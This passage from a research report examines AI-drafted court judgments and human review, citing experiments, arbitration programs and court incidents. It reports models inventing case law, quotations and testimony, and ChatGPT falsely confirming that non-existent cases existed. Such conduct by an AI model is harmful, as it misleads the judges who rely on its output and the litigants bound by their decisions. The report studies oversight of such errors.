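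The test by Li and colleagues is closest to a judge step's task, because the reviewer has a judgment and the facts but no answer key. But the errors in those judgments may be unusually easy to find, because the students made them by a few fixed methods, sometimes by pasting in reasons from another case, and the prompt limited the models to checking the charge, prison term and fine. The facts were always correct, so the test did not measure whether a model could detect that an earlier stage had misread the evidence.

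Errors that real courts make seem to be much harder to catch than the errors in the edited judgments. On the edited judgments, the average of Qwen3-Max's catch rate and the share of sound judgments it accepted was about 90%. On the same measure, the best pipeline in *AppellateGen* scored 67% at predicting which real judgments an appeal court would reverse. The models and areas of law differ, and not every reversal means the first court made a mistake. Even so, a judge step would probably catch a smaller share of real courts' errors than the 94% caught in the edited judgments.

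## Experiments with human judges and human reviewers

A court that used a pipeline to draft judgments would normally have a human judge read each draft before signing it. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, call this the "simulated judgments" model, in which language models contribute to the opinion while the human judge keeps ultimate control over the reasoning and responsibility for the decision. How much control the judge keeps in practice depends on what people do when a machine has already given them an answer. Some experiments test this directly by giving people a program's output to use or check. In others, models and human judges decide the same case separately, which suggests what a judge might want to change in a draft.

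### One appeal, 31 judges and a model

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Versions of the case differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. On a strict view of the law, only the precedent should have affected the result.

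When GPT-4o decided the case under nearly the same conditions, precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried prompts meant to make the model act more like the judges, with little or no success.

The results are less certain for the judges than for the model, because researchers can run a model many times but had only 31 judges. If about half of the judges saw each version of the precedent, and they upheld the lower court about half the time overall, the two groups would have had to differ by about 35 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The experiment therefore can't show that judges ignore precedent. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, since the results for the judges came out in the 2010s and could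 have been in its training data.

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used newer models and a more technical question. After a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska, a court in Wyoming or South Dakota had to decide which state's law governed the claim. The test compared a fixed rule for making this choice with a more flexible standard. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time under both the rule and the standard. Human judges followed it somewhat more often under the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said the judges had reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual or legal errors.

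### Whether a judge should follow rules strictly

Legal scholars use the term "formalist" for a decision-maker who applies the rules and ignores everything else. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says the war crimes result shows "either the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom".

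The argument for formalism is that people in the same legal position should get the same result. A judge who is lenient towards a likeable defendant is, by comparison, harsh towards an unlikeable one who did the same thing. People can also plan around rules that courts apply consistently. And some of the judges' departures from the law in the accident case are hard to defend as wisdom because they were plain mistakes.

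Posner argues against it by pointing to the students, who also followed the law strictly. Posner and Saran write that most people would agree the students were not qualified to be judges. On this view, judges learn from experience when a rule leads to a bad result in an unusual case. A flexible standard is also meant to leave room for judgment, so a decision that the experiment counted as an error may have been a legitimate use of discretion. Posner adds that models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and may leave out the judges' actual reasons.

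Both arguments seem right for different parts of a judgment. In the Song case, nobody would want sympathy for an injured child to change the total of the proved medical bills. The sum for distress is different, because the court has to judge how serious the harm was. A formalist judge step could help identify where a draft departs from a rule, as long as the human judge can decide that the departure is justified.

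Irrelevant influences can also affect models. In the civil court simulation by Chen and colleagues, changing the order of the evidence lowered the scores of a model's judgments. Wills notes that the order of evidence, and being asked for an evaluation partway through, can influence even legal professionals who assess criminal cases. A draft might similarly influence judges through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. A judge who reads a proposed award of 44,520 yuan before looking at the receipts may settle on a higher sum than one who starts with the receipts.

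### Checking default judgments in Los Angeles

The most detailed recent experiment on human review concerns default judgments, which a court gives when the defendant never responds. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on claims by companies that buy unpaid debts. The court's staff review as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each, usually with no opponent to point out mistakes.

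The researchers built a program that checks each case against seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued in time and whether the documents prove that it owns the debt. The program searches the court file, and GPT-4.1 picks out quotations that bear on each requirement. Ordinary code then looks for those quotations in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model marks each requirement as satisfied or not and explains why, with links to the quoted pages. The program checks a plaintiff's papers and doesn't write a judgment, but its user, much like a human judge with a draft, must decide whether to accept a machine's conclusions about a file.

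All 66 participants were law students. After 80 minutes of training, each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the reviews used the program's recommendations. Average accuracy per requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher with the program, and students were 26% faster. They saved about 13 seconds per requirement, or roughly a minute and a half per case.

The table gives the catch rates and false alarm rates for 204 reviews in each group.

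| What the defect should lead to | Defective cases | Caught without the program | Caught with it | False alarms without it | False alarms with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of the request | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Corrected papers | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

For the most serious defects, the improvement from 73% to 82% comes from a single case. The fall in false alarms is better supported because it rests on 193 sound cases. Even so, students with the program wrongly found a serious defect in about 17 sound cases and correctly identified only nine cases that had one, so a court would need to check those rejections again. The largest gain in catching defects was for requests that asked for too much money, where students caught 17 of 18 with the program and 11 without it.

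The study's design may have affected the comparison. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, which could have lowered the catch rate of the slower, unaided group. The answer key was the majority answer of three research assistants, who were also law students and agreed only moderately on two requirements. But both groups had a checklist and more time than court staff get, so the program might help more in a real courthouse, where Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study.

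Two earlier experiments tested only law students. In one, 59 students completed legal drafting tasks much faster with GPT-4, with little or no change in quality. In the other, 206 students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but summaries alone saved no time and did not improve quality. A pipeline may therefore help a human judge more by marking the relevant lines in the original file than by providing a short summary.

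### Accepting too much and overriding too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In the Los Angeles experiment, Worledge and colleagues looked for this bias in cases where the program was wrong. Students caught most of the program's mistakes but accepted some in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from accepting correct advice.

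Averaged over the seven requirements, the program alone was right about 93% of the time, compared with 88% for students alone and 94% for students using the program. Most of the improvement therefore came from the program. The students' review added about one percentage point, which may be due to chance. On whether the request matched the original complaint, students using the program did slightly worse than the program alone (91% against 93%).

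Research on risk scores gives more evidence about real judges. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date, and judges in many American courts see them before deciding whether to release a defendant. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed this research and found that the scores had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

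In the first randomised field trial, which had a sample of 1,891, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time but erred about as often in predicting new offences as judges who didn't see it. Many of the judges might have made the recommended decision anyway, so the 70% doesn't measure how much they relied on the score. Another study found that judges used such recommendations less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if they were growing complacent.

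Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. This is reassuring about risk scores but may not apply to drafts. A score is one piece of advice, and the judge still has to make and explain the decision. A draft judgment already contains a decision and an explanation, so rejecting it means much more work. A draft may also be more persuasive than a score because it reads well.

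Frequent overrides are not always a sign of good supervision. In a study of 62 judges, some who departed from the recommendations did better than the algorithm. Others did worse, partly because they were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will offend or miss court. A human judge, like a judge step, can make a correct draft worse by giving weight to a detail that matters little. A court would have to check whether the changes to drafts were right, rather than count them.

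### Sitting judges with a drafting assistant

The largest experiment with sitting judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), took place in Pakistan. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group of 1,197 got the chatbot and training in how to use it for judicial work, including how to check its sources. The second group of 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The third group of 182 got only the general course.

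Judges who took the targeted training used the chatbot about four times as much as those who took the general course. Districts with more of these targeted-training judges resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of them, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, and the judges did not report working longer hours.

It is harder to tell whether the judgments were as good. A model grader compared opinions each judge had written before and after the experiment, and the later ones from judges with the chatbot did slightly better. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers also compared pairs of opinions. Their combined assessment agreed with the model about 71% of the time, close to the 73% agreement between the two lawyers. The model can therefore grade writing and reasoning about as consistently as these lawyers, but the comparison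 covered only how clearly an opinion presented the facts and argued the law, so an opinion that left out an important document could still have done well.

Appeal rates are also an indirect measure, and Mehmood and colleagues call them a proxy for quality. A party may accept a wrong judgment because an appeal costs too much, or because a well-written opinion makes an appeal look hopeless. The small fall in appeals is some evidence against a large increase in serious errors, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the judges caught.

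The result also applies only partly to pipelines, because judges mainly asked JudgeGPT to explain legal concepts and support their drafting. The targeted training led them to use it more for improving and summarising text, and less for writing whole texts or answering open-ended legal questions, where its output is harder to check. Judges who had done most of the reasoning themselves were well placed to notice a mistake, but a judge who receives a finished judgment from a pipeline has not done that reasoning.

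### Little time and few errors

The average judge in the Pakistani experiment decided 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, or a little over half an hour per case. Staff in Los Angeles have four minutes. Any estimate of how many errors human reviewers catch therefore depends on how much time they had.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes evidence that patent examiners search less and grant more patents after a promotion, which gives them fewer hours for each application. The patents they grant are then less likely to be valid. Naito also points to research showing that people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. A more accurate pipeline could therefore lead to less careful review.

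A better pipeline could lead to more wrong judgments if human judges catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that a court reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 10% are wrong, and catches 60% of the wrong ones. It issues 40 wrong judgments. A better pipeline then halves the error rate to 5%, but the court uses the time saved to process 2,000 drafts, so 100 are still wrong. If the judges now catch only 40% of these because they have less time for each draft and expect fewer problems, the court issues 60 wrong judgments. The share of judgments that are wrong falls from about 4% to 3%, but more people receive a wrong judgment.

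A court could keep reviewers alert by occasionally adding drafts with known errors to their work and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. This would also measure how often they catch such errors. The court would need to make sure none of those drafts could be issued.

### Omissions, and the comparison with human clerks

Spending more time with the draft does little to help a reviewer find omissions. Williams argues that a reviewer can find them only by redoing the work. For example, a New York judge has complained that AI-generated court filings often ignore the appeal court decisions that control the case.

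The design of the Los Angeles program reduces this problem by giving the reviewer a fixed list of things that must be in the file and a quotation for each. A student can open the quoted page and check in seconds whether it proves, for example, the date of the last payment. But the quotation doesn't help if the program has missed another page that contradicts it. To find that page, the student has to search the whole file, and the files averaged about 55 pages. Students caught only three of six defects in the company's proof that it owned the debt, with or without the program.

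Defenders of AI drafting can reply that human judges have always had the problem of omissions they can't see. In many courts, clerks read the file, do the research and write a draft. The judge who signs it can't see what the clerk overlooked without redoing the work, which would defeat the purpose of having a clerk. So if unseen omissions make a machine's draft unacceptable, they should count against a clerk's draft too.

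Human staff miss many errors. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted. In 4% of them, a serious defect should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the sum awarded was too high. Among more than 90 cases selected only because the company had asked for a default judgment, six had a serious defect, and the court had rejected none of them on the audited requirements. These were very quick reviews of routine claims, so the figures don't show how often a clerk with several days for one judgment leaves something out.

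The reply shows that courts shouldn't compare a pipeline with perfect research, but not that a pipeline is as safe as a clerk. A judge can ask a clerk which documents they read and why they left out the doctor's opinion, and over a year the judge learns where that clerk tends to go wrong. A model can also generate reasons when asked, but Posner warns that those reasons may not be what produced its decision. People's explanations can be unreliable too, as Posner's account of judicial opinions implies, though a clerk remembers doing the work.

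A clerk who tends to overlook a certain kind of provision affects the cases of one judge or a few. If hundreds of courts use the same pipeline and its search regularly misses that kind of provision, they will all make the same omission. The models' perfect consistency in the accident case would then be a disadvantage, because nobody would see two courts reach different results and ask why.

Direct comparisons of clerks and models are still informal. Stanford Law School's *Law Clerk vs. AI?* reports on one such courthouse test. It quotes Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor who has studied legal hallucinations, as saying, "It's playing Russian roulette with the law." Whether the risk is that high depends on how often clerks and models make serious mistakes and how many of those mistakes the judge catches. Williams writes that evidence on these points doesn't exist for legal AI. The Los Angeles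 experiment now provides some, but only for law students doing one narrow task.

A court can't find every omission without redoing every case, but it can redo a random sample and estimate how often omissions occur. Williams therefore goes too far in arguing that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents on the grounds that a finding about one document can't be applied to the next. Research assistants did something similar in the Los Angeles audit, spending about 14 minutes on each case instead of four. A court could test drafts from clerks and from a pipeline this way, without telling the people redoing the work which is which.

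## Records from courts and arbitration

Public records rarely contain checks of that kind. Courts and arbitration bodies describe how they set up their systems, and some publish usage figures or surveys. Most evidence of mistakes comes from individual cases in which someone found an error in a decision that a human judge or arbitrator had already issued.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

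In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute by issuing an award, the equivalent of a court judgment. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading arbitration provider, launched a program that drafts awards in construction disputes. The program handles only two-party cases without live witnesses, and both parties must agree to use it. Its training material included more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*.

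The table shows who checks each text, based on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, its public description of the process.

| Text the program writes | Parties | Human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and law | Confirm or correct them | Receives the confirmed versions |
| Summary of the whole case, its key issues and a timeline | Comment on them | Reads them with the comments |
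| Analyses of the key issues | Do not see them | Gives feedback to the program |
| Draft award | Do not see it | Revises, finalises and issues it |

The parties check the summary at the stage where omissions are hardest for anyone else to find. If the Song case went through this process and the summary left out the doctor's opinion, Song would probably notice, having submitted it. The check is weaker when an omission helps the party who submitted the document. If the summary included the opinion but left out the doctor's condition that someone examine the scar again in a year, Song would have no reason to complain. The kindergarten would have a reason, but it would notice the omission only if it compared the summary with the document.

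After that, the arbitrator is the only person who can catch a mistake before the award is final. The parties would not see an invented authority in the draft, or an award for future treatment that no evidence supported. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025) makes the arbitrator responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies. The arbitrator can correct the analysis of each issue before the program drafts the award, which is easier than finding the same mistake in a finished text. The draft also cites the record, but the published steps do not specify whether the arbitrator must read the contracts and invoices or can work from the summaries.

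The AAA advertises that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. These figures probably don't come from completed cases. The AAA gave nearly the same ones in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing". The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the program had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a different AAA estimate, that cases would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. That would make them 40–50% faster, about twice the advertised improvement.

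The AAA's description of the program does not give the number of cases or the rate at which arbitrators change the draft. That rate should be possible to calculate, because the program writes the draft and the arbitrator then finalises it. It would be more useful if it separated changes of wording from changes to the sum or the winner. If arbitrators almost never changed the result, that could be because the drafts were very good or because the arbitrators reviewed them very lightly.

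### Suggestions for one section at a time

JusBuild, an Italian research system, involves the human judge much earlier. *Enhancing legal document building with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Buffa, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) describes a text editor in which the judge writes a judgment section by section. The program shows two separate sets of suggestions for the current section, one copied from earlier judgments and one written by a language model. The judge can import a suggestion unchanged, edit it after importing it, or ignore them all.

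To find similar judgments, the program compares each section the judge has already written with the same kind of section in past cases. It converts the sections to embeddings, adds up the distances between them, and picks the judgments with the smallest totals. The program then gives the model the closest judgment, the section that came next in that judgment, and the judge's text so far, and instructs the model to write the next section.

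In this design, the human judge writes the first account of the facts, so the program can't drop a document before the judge has read the file. But the program can also suggest what to decide. If the court in the closest earlier case awarded compensation for future treatment, the model may propose the same for Song even though Song's evidence is weaker. The prompt includes no separate search of the statutes, so it contains only the law that the earlier judgment or the judge has already mentioned. If that law is out of date, the suggestion may also be out of date.

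Buffa and colleagues also want to add new judgments to the collection. If one judge accepts a mistake, the system could then show it to other judges, this time among the suggestions copied from real judgments, where it would look more trustworthy.

The system was tested on Italian civil judgments from 12 courts and on decisions of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The test measured how similar the system's suggestions were to the text that came next in the original documents. As in other drafting tests, similar wording doesn't establish that a suggestion is legally correct. The test also can't show how often a judge would import a bad suggestion, although an editor like this could easily record every import and edit.

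### Figures from courts

The Superior Court of Québec tested tools that were even further removed from deciding cases. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges used nine assistants for tasks such as revising text, translating, finding provisions and checking citations. The court did not authorise the assistants to draft judgments or interpret the law, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). The assistants had no automatic access to case files, so a judge had to paste in each excerpt or question.

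The judges held 893 sessions with the assistants in 98 days, or about three per judge per week. More than half were with the writing assistant. The court also tested the assistants with 90 questions it had made up. The writing and translation assistants scored between 9.3 and 9.8 out of 10, and the legal research assistants scored between 7.8 and 9.0.

The test found one hallucination, in the assistant meant to verify and format legal citations. A judge using it to catch invented authorities could therefore have ended up with a new error. The published summary does not give the number of questions for each assistant, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. One failure in 90 questions would be a fairly good result, but one in ten citation checks would not.

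Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 89% found the tools' limitations manageable, and none reported that AI had influenced a judicial decision. These self-reports are weaker evidence than an experiment, because people often don't notice when a suggestion has influenced them. Still, a tool that rephrases a judge's own paragraph has fewer chances to change the result than one that proposes an award.

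Partway through the trial, Microsoft updated the platform, which changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to test everything again. Any catch rate measured for a judge step could also become outdated if the court doesn't control when its supplier changes the model.

The court planned to make the most-used assistants permanent. In September 2026, however, Quebec's courts said in joint guidelines that judges had no approved, secure institutional tool of this kind, as CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports.

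Courts elsewhere have introduced tools that come closer to drafting. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court launched MARIA in December 2024 to write case summaries, reports on appeals and initial analyses of certain complaints. The Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, China, launched a system in June 2024 that assists with filing, reading the case file, hearings and drafting. Both courts leave the decision to human judges. The courts described these functions at launch, before they could know how often judges would change the drafts.

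The experiments in Pakistan and Los Angeles provide better figures, but neither tested a full pipeline that hands a finished judgment to a human judge.

### The Quebec fraud judgment

In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment appeared to rely on cases that do not exist. The court had ordered the defendants in a commercial fraud case to pay more than $120 million, and they have appealed. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that they allege the judgment includes invented Supreme Court of Canada case law. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI.

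*AI can't be trusted for decision-making in the courtroom* (Charbonneau, 2026) quotes the law professor Robert Diab on the appeal. According to Diab, the defendants claim that the judge relied heavily on an invented case for a rule of law that does not exist, misdescribed real authorities, and relied on testimony that no witness gave.

If a model did produce these passages, the errors could have come from different stages. A model can invent a case when it writes about the law without retrieving sources. It can invent testimony when it summarises a long hearing, or when it drafts the reasons and fills a gap in the evidence with a plausible statement. A judge step could catch the false testimony only if it had the hearing transcript.

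The two allegations also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone with a legal database can search for a Supreme Court case in a few minutes, but showing that a witness never said something requires the transcript or recording of the whole hearing and knowledge of where to look. The defendants had been through the trial and had over $120 million at stake, so they had the knowledge and a strong reason to check.

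The judgment had passed at least one check, since the court issued it in the judge's name. The published accounts don't show whether anyone else at the court looked up the citations.

### Two American orders that skipped review

Two American federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 and later explained the withdrawals in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, released in October 2025.

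Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey allowed shareholders to continue a lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. The company's lawyers then wrote to him that his opinion contained quotations that were not in the cited cases, misstated the outcomes of some of those cases, and attributed statements to the defendants that they had not made. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, but lawyers in a separate shareholder lawsuit had already cited it. He explained in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against the policy of his chambers (the judge's office and staff).

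Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public schools. Lawyers for the state found that his order named parties who were not in the case, quoted words that were not in the law, and cited declarations that were not in the record. Wingate replaced the order and later wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the original by combining information from the public case file.

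The intern's research corresponds to a pipeline's legal search stage, which in this case returned false descriptions of real cases. Wingate's clerk used the tool more like a case structurer and drafter, and a faulty summary of the file would be likely to produce the errors about parties and declarations. A judge step with the original file might have caught most of Wingate's errors, but it would have needed the full text of the cited cases to catch the legal errors in Neals's opinion.

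Both judges wrote that the court had published an early draft before the usual review, which includes checking citations. If so, the cases provide very little evidence of how many errors that review normally catches, but they show that a court can issue a draft that nobody has approved. The six-stage program and the VERDICT pipeline have the same weakness.

A court could prevent this with ordinary software that blocks publication of an order until a named person has confirmed each citation. Wingate's new procedure is a similar manual check that requires a second person to review every draft, with copies of the cited cases attached.

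### Errors copied from a party's filing

The errors in the New Jersey and Mississippi orders began in the judges' chambers, but those in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, apparently came from one of the parties. The trial court's order denying the wife's request to reopen the divorce relied on two cases that did not exist. She pointed this out on appeal, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, so the trial court had to consider her request again.

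The appeals court noted that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order, but it made no finding about how the invented cases got into it. In some American courts, judges ask the winning side to write a proposed order, which they can then sign. The trial judge could have looked up the two invented cases in the order. The appeals court also found that 11 of the 15 citations in the lawyer's appeal brief were bogus.

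A judge who signs a lawyer's proposed order is in much the same position as one who signs a pipeline's draft, because both receive a finished text they did not research themselves. The lawyer's draft is more obviously one-sided, which should make a careful judge more suspicious. The opponent may also have had a chance to read the underlying arguments before the judge ruled. If an error begins in the judge's chambers, however, the parties usually first see it in the decision.

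This opportunity to object often exposes errors. Justice David Masuhara of the Supreme Court of British Columbia, interviewed by National Magazine, described a family case in which a lawyer withdrew two invented authorities after opposing counsel couldn't find them. In a later case before him, a lawyer found that 20 cases in the other side's submission were AI-generated. Masuhara now asks parties to submit full decisions rather than just names and citations. This makes it harder to submit an invented case, but a model can also write a whole decision, so the court still has to confirm that the text came from an official source.

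A judge step can miss errors that the draft copies from the case file. If Song's lawyer cited an invented case, that case would be in the original case text. A judge step that compared the draft with the file would find a match and might treat it as confirmation. It could catch the error only by checking an outside source, such as an official database of judgments.

Asking a model whether a case exists is an inadequate check. In *Mavundla v MEC*, a South African case from January 2025, only two of the nine cases cited in an application existed, and the application cited one of those two incorrectly. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes how Judge Bezuidenhout tested ChatGPT by entering one of the dubious citations. ChatGPT falsely confirmed that the case existed and was relevant. It also confirmed a second case that the court could not find, and named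 its supposed judge. Newer models with access to a case database would probably do better, but a judge step that has only the draft and its own training is in the same position as ChatGPT in this test.

Readers can't always tell from a decision alone whether the decision-maker, an assistant or a party first produced a false citation. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes *FJL v TGO*, another South African case, in which a judgment contained eleven discrepancies, including a non-existent case. An appeal judge thought AI was the most plausible explanation for at least the non-existent case, but made no finding that anyone had used it. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that an arbitration award, later annulled by a Quebec court, cited three non-existent court cases and a fake academic article.

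### Reconciling car payments with ChatGPT

In *Absa Bank v Masina*, the judge used a model for calculation and told the parties about it. Absa, a South African bank, wanted to repossess a 2020 Mercedes-Benz because the buyer, Masina, had fallen 98,204.30 rand behind on his payments. Masina argued that the bank had not counted payments he made by hand after a debit order stopped.

According to Mawson, Judge Wentzel-Thompson asked ChatGPT to match each payment in Masina's records to an entry in the bank's ledger. The judge found that the bank had counted the payments, and ordered Masina to return the car. The August 2026 judgment discloses the use of ChatGPT and states that the judge examined its reconciliation of the records and was satisfied that it was accurate. Mawson reports no error in the reconciliation.

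Matching payments to ledger entries suits a model better than setting a sum for distress, because each match has a right answer that a person can check against two documents. But a model can still produce a convincing table with a mistake in it. Suppose Masina had made three payments of 5,000 rand and the ledger showed only two. If the model matched two of the payments to the same ledger entry, the bank would appear to have counted all three, and a reviewer who looked up each payment would find an entry for it. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to check that no ledger entry appears twice or compare the totals of both columns.

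A spreadsheet could do both checks and would give the same answer every time. A pipeline could use a model to read the bank statements, which may come in different formats, and leave the matching and the totals to ordinary code. The human judge would then mainly need to check whether the model had read every page. Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst interviewed by Mawson, also sees value in using AI to reconcile evidence if the judge checks the original records, including for anything the AI left out or assumed.

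Because the judgment discloses where the reconciliation came from, Masina's lawyers know which part of the reasoning to test first. Without that disclosure, the table would have looked like the judge's own work.

### Why the reports don't give an error rate

A list of known failures has no denominator, meaning the total number of decisions in which someone used a model. The number of reported failures depends on three things:

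reported failures = N × e × d

The expected number of publicly reported failures is N × e × d, where N is the number of decisions written with a model's help, e is the share that contain a serious error, and d is the chance that someone finds the error and makes it public. Ten reported failures could come from 1,000 decisions with a 2% error rate if half of the errors were made public, which would leave ten unreported. They could also come from 100,000 decisions with a 1% error rate if only one error in a hundred were made public, which would leave 990 unreported.

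None of these numbers is known. In arbitration, even N is hard to estimate because proceedings are confidential, as Bloomberg Government notes. Research on fictitious citations produced a count of 249, but an article by National Magazine notes that this covers only those that judges and other adjudicators catch and write about. The count also consists mainly of parties' filings, so it would not give an error rate for judgments even if it were complete.

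The chance of discovery also depends on the type of error. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 judgments contain an error: 100 cite an invented case and 900 overlook a document. If people discover half of the invented cases but only 1% of the overlooked documents, the public will hear of 50 invented cases and nine overlooked documents. Invented cases would then make up 85% of the reports but only 10% of the errors. The actual reported failures follow this pattern. Nearly all involve citations, quotations or names that someone could look up. None of the reports described here began with the discovery that a judgment had overlooked a document like the opinion about Song's scar.

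Other errors are also hard to trace to AI. A description of Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* includes the question of how anyone could detect heavy reliance on AI without obvious hallucinations. A model's misreading of a contract may be worded just like a judge's, so it looks like an ordinary ground of appeal and doesn't raise suspicion of AI as an invented case does. The reports therefore probably overstate the share of errors that involve invented authority, and they may miss many cases in which a model affected the result.

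Finally, whether an error is discovered depends on who lost. In the New Jersey, Mississippi and Georgia cases, and in the appeal over the Quebec judgment, the losing side made the complaint. The loser has a reason to check every line, while the winner has little reason to report an error that helped it. Some losing parties can't check, because they have no lawyer or never took part in the case. In the Los Angeles default judgments, for example, researchers found the errors by going back through the files.

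## Who must decide, and what oversight the rules require

A losing party who finds an invented case in a decision can argue that the decision is legally wrong or, more seriously, that the appointed judge or arbitrator did not really decide the case. Courts have long heard the second complaint about clerks and assistants, and some now face it about language models.

### The rule against delegation

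Someone with a legal power to decide must use it personally unless the law allows them to delegate it. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court case about an arbitrator's award, Justice Martin Sheehan explained why this rule covers AI. The parties had chosen that arbitrator and were entitled to that person's decision. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects nobody else's opinion. Writing reasons also tests a decision, because people who try to justify a first impression sometimes discover that it was wrong.

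A pipeline removes that test because the draft already justifies its result. However, Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a comment on the Quebec ruling, suggests AI could give clearer reasons than a person working alone. It also warns that a lazy decision-maker may let the AI decide.

Sheehan accepted research assistants, clerks, translation and help with citations under the rule, as long as the decision-maker stays responsible for the drafting. He also quoted Canadian Judicial Council guidelines that forbid judges to delegate their decision-making power to an assistant or a computer program. Sheehan read this as a ban on having AI draft a decision, but the passage he quoted mentions only the power to decide. Drafting and deciding can be separate tasks, and courts had to distinguish them long before anyone used a language model.

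### When someone else writes the draft

In *Total Support Management v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal considered the case of an arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, whose assistant had written the first draft of his award. The losing company learned this from Reynolds's bill and accused him of delegating his decision, but the court found no misconduct.

The assistant was Dario Milo, who wrote the article on the South African school-fees case discussed earlier. Milo recalls that he based the draft on Reynolds's views and directions, and that Reynolds then restructured it and changed its substance. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. The court's test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

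A Belgian court took a similar approach in a dispute between the company Emek and the European Union. According to the law firm Singleton, the ruling allowed a tribunal's secretary to draft the award if the tribunal reviewed the file and then reviewed, corrected and approved the text. Reading only the draft would not meet that condition.

A dispute in South Africa's Labour Court more closely resembles a judge step that rewrites the draft. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Writing an arbitration award* describes how an arbitration body sent a draft award to a "quality controller", who added a paragraph on the remedy. The arbitrator signed the new version, which ordered the employer to pay about 1.65 million rand, without considering the changes. The court accepted that quality control can go beyond editing and formatting, but held that it must not take over the arbitrator's powers.

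In these cases, unlike in a typical pipeline, the decision came before the draft. Reynolds told his assistant what to write. In the six-stage program, the draft comes first, and the human judge may not yet have formed any view of the case. The judge can still decide it by reading the file, considering each disputed issue and agreeing with the draft. But the judge needs their own answer to questions such as whether Song has proved the need for future treatment, and a signature doesn't show that they have one.

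### The annulled Quebec award

The dispute before Sheehan began when Osman, a care provider, claimed about $1,225,000 from a public health authority for 23 months without payment. Their agreement required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the notice did not come until August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

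Jeanniot's award relied on an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The case numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The number for the earlier award resembled that of a real labour decision, but that decision was about a 30-day limit in a statute, and Jeanniot had cited the earlier award for a 30-day limit in a contract. His own award cited no other authorities except in its summaries of the parties' arguments.

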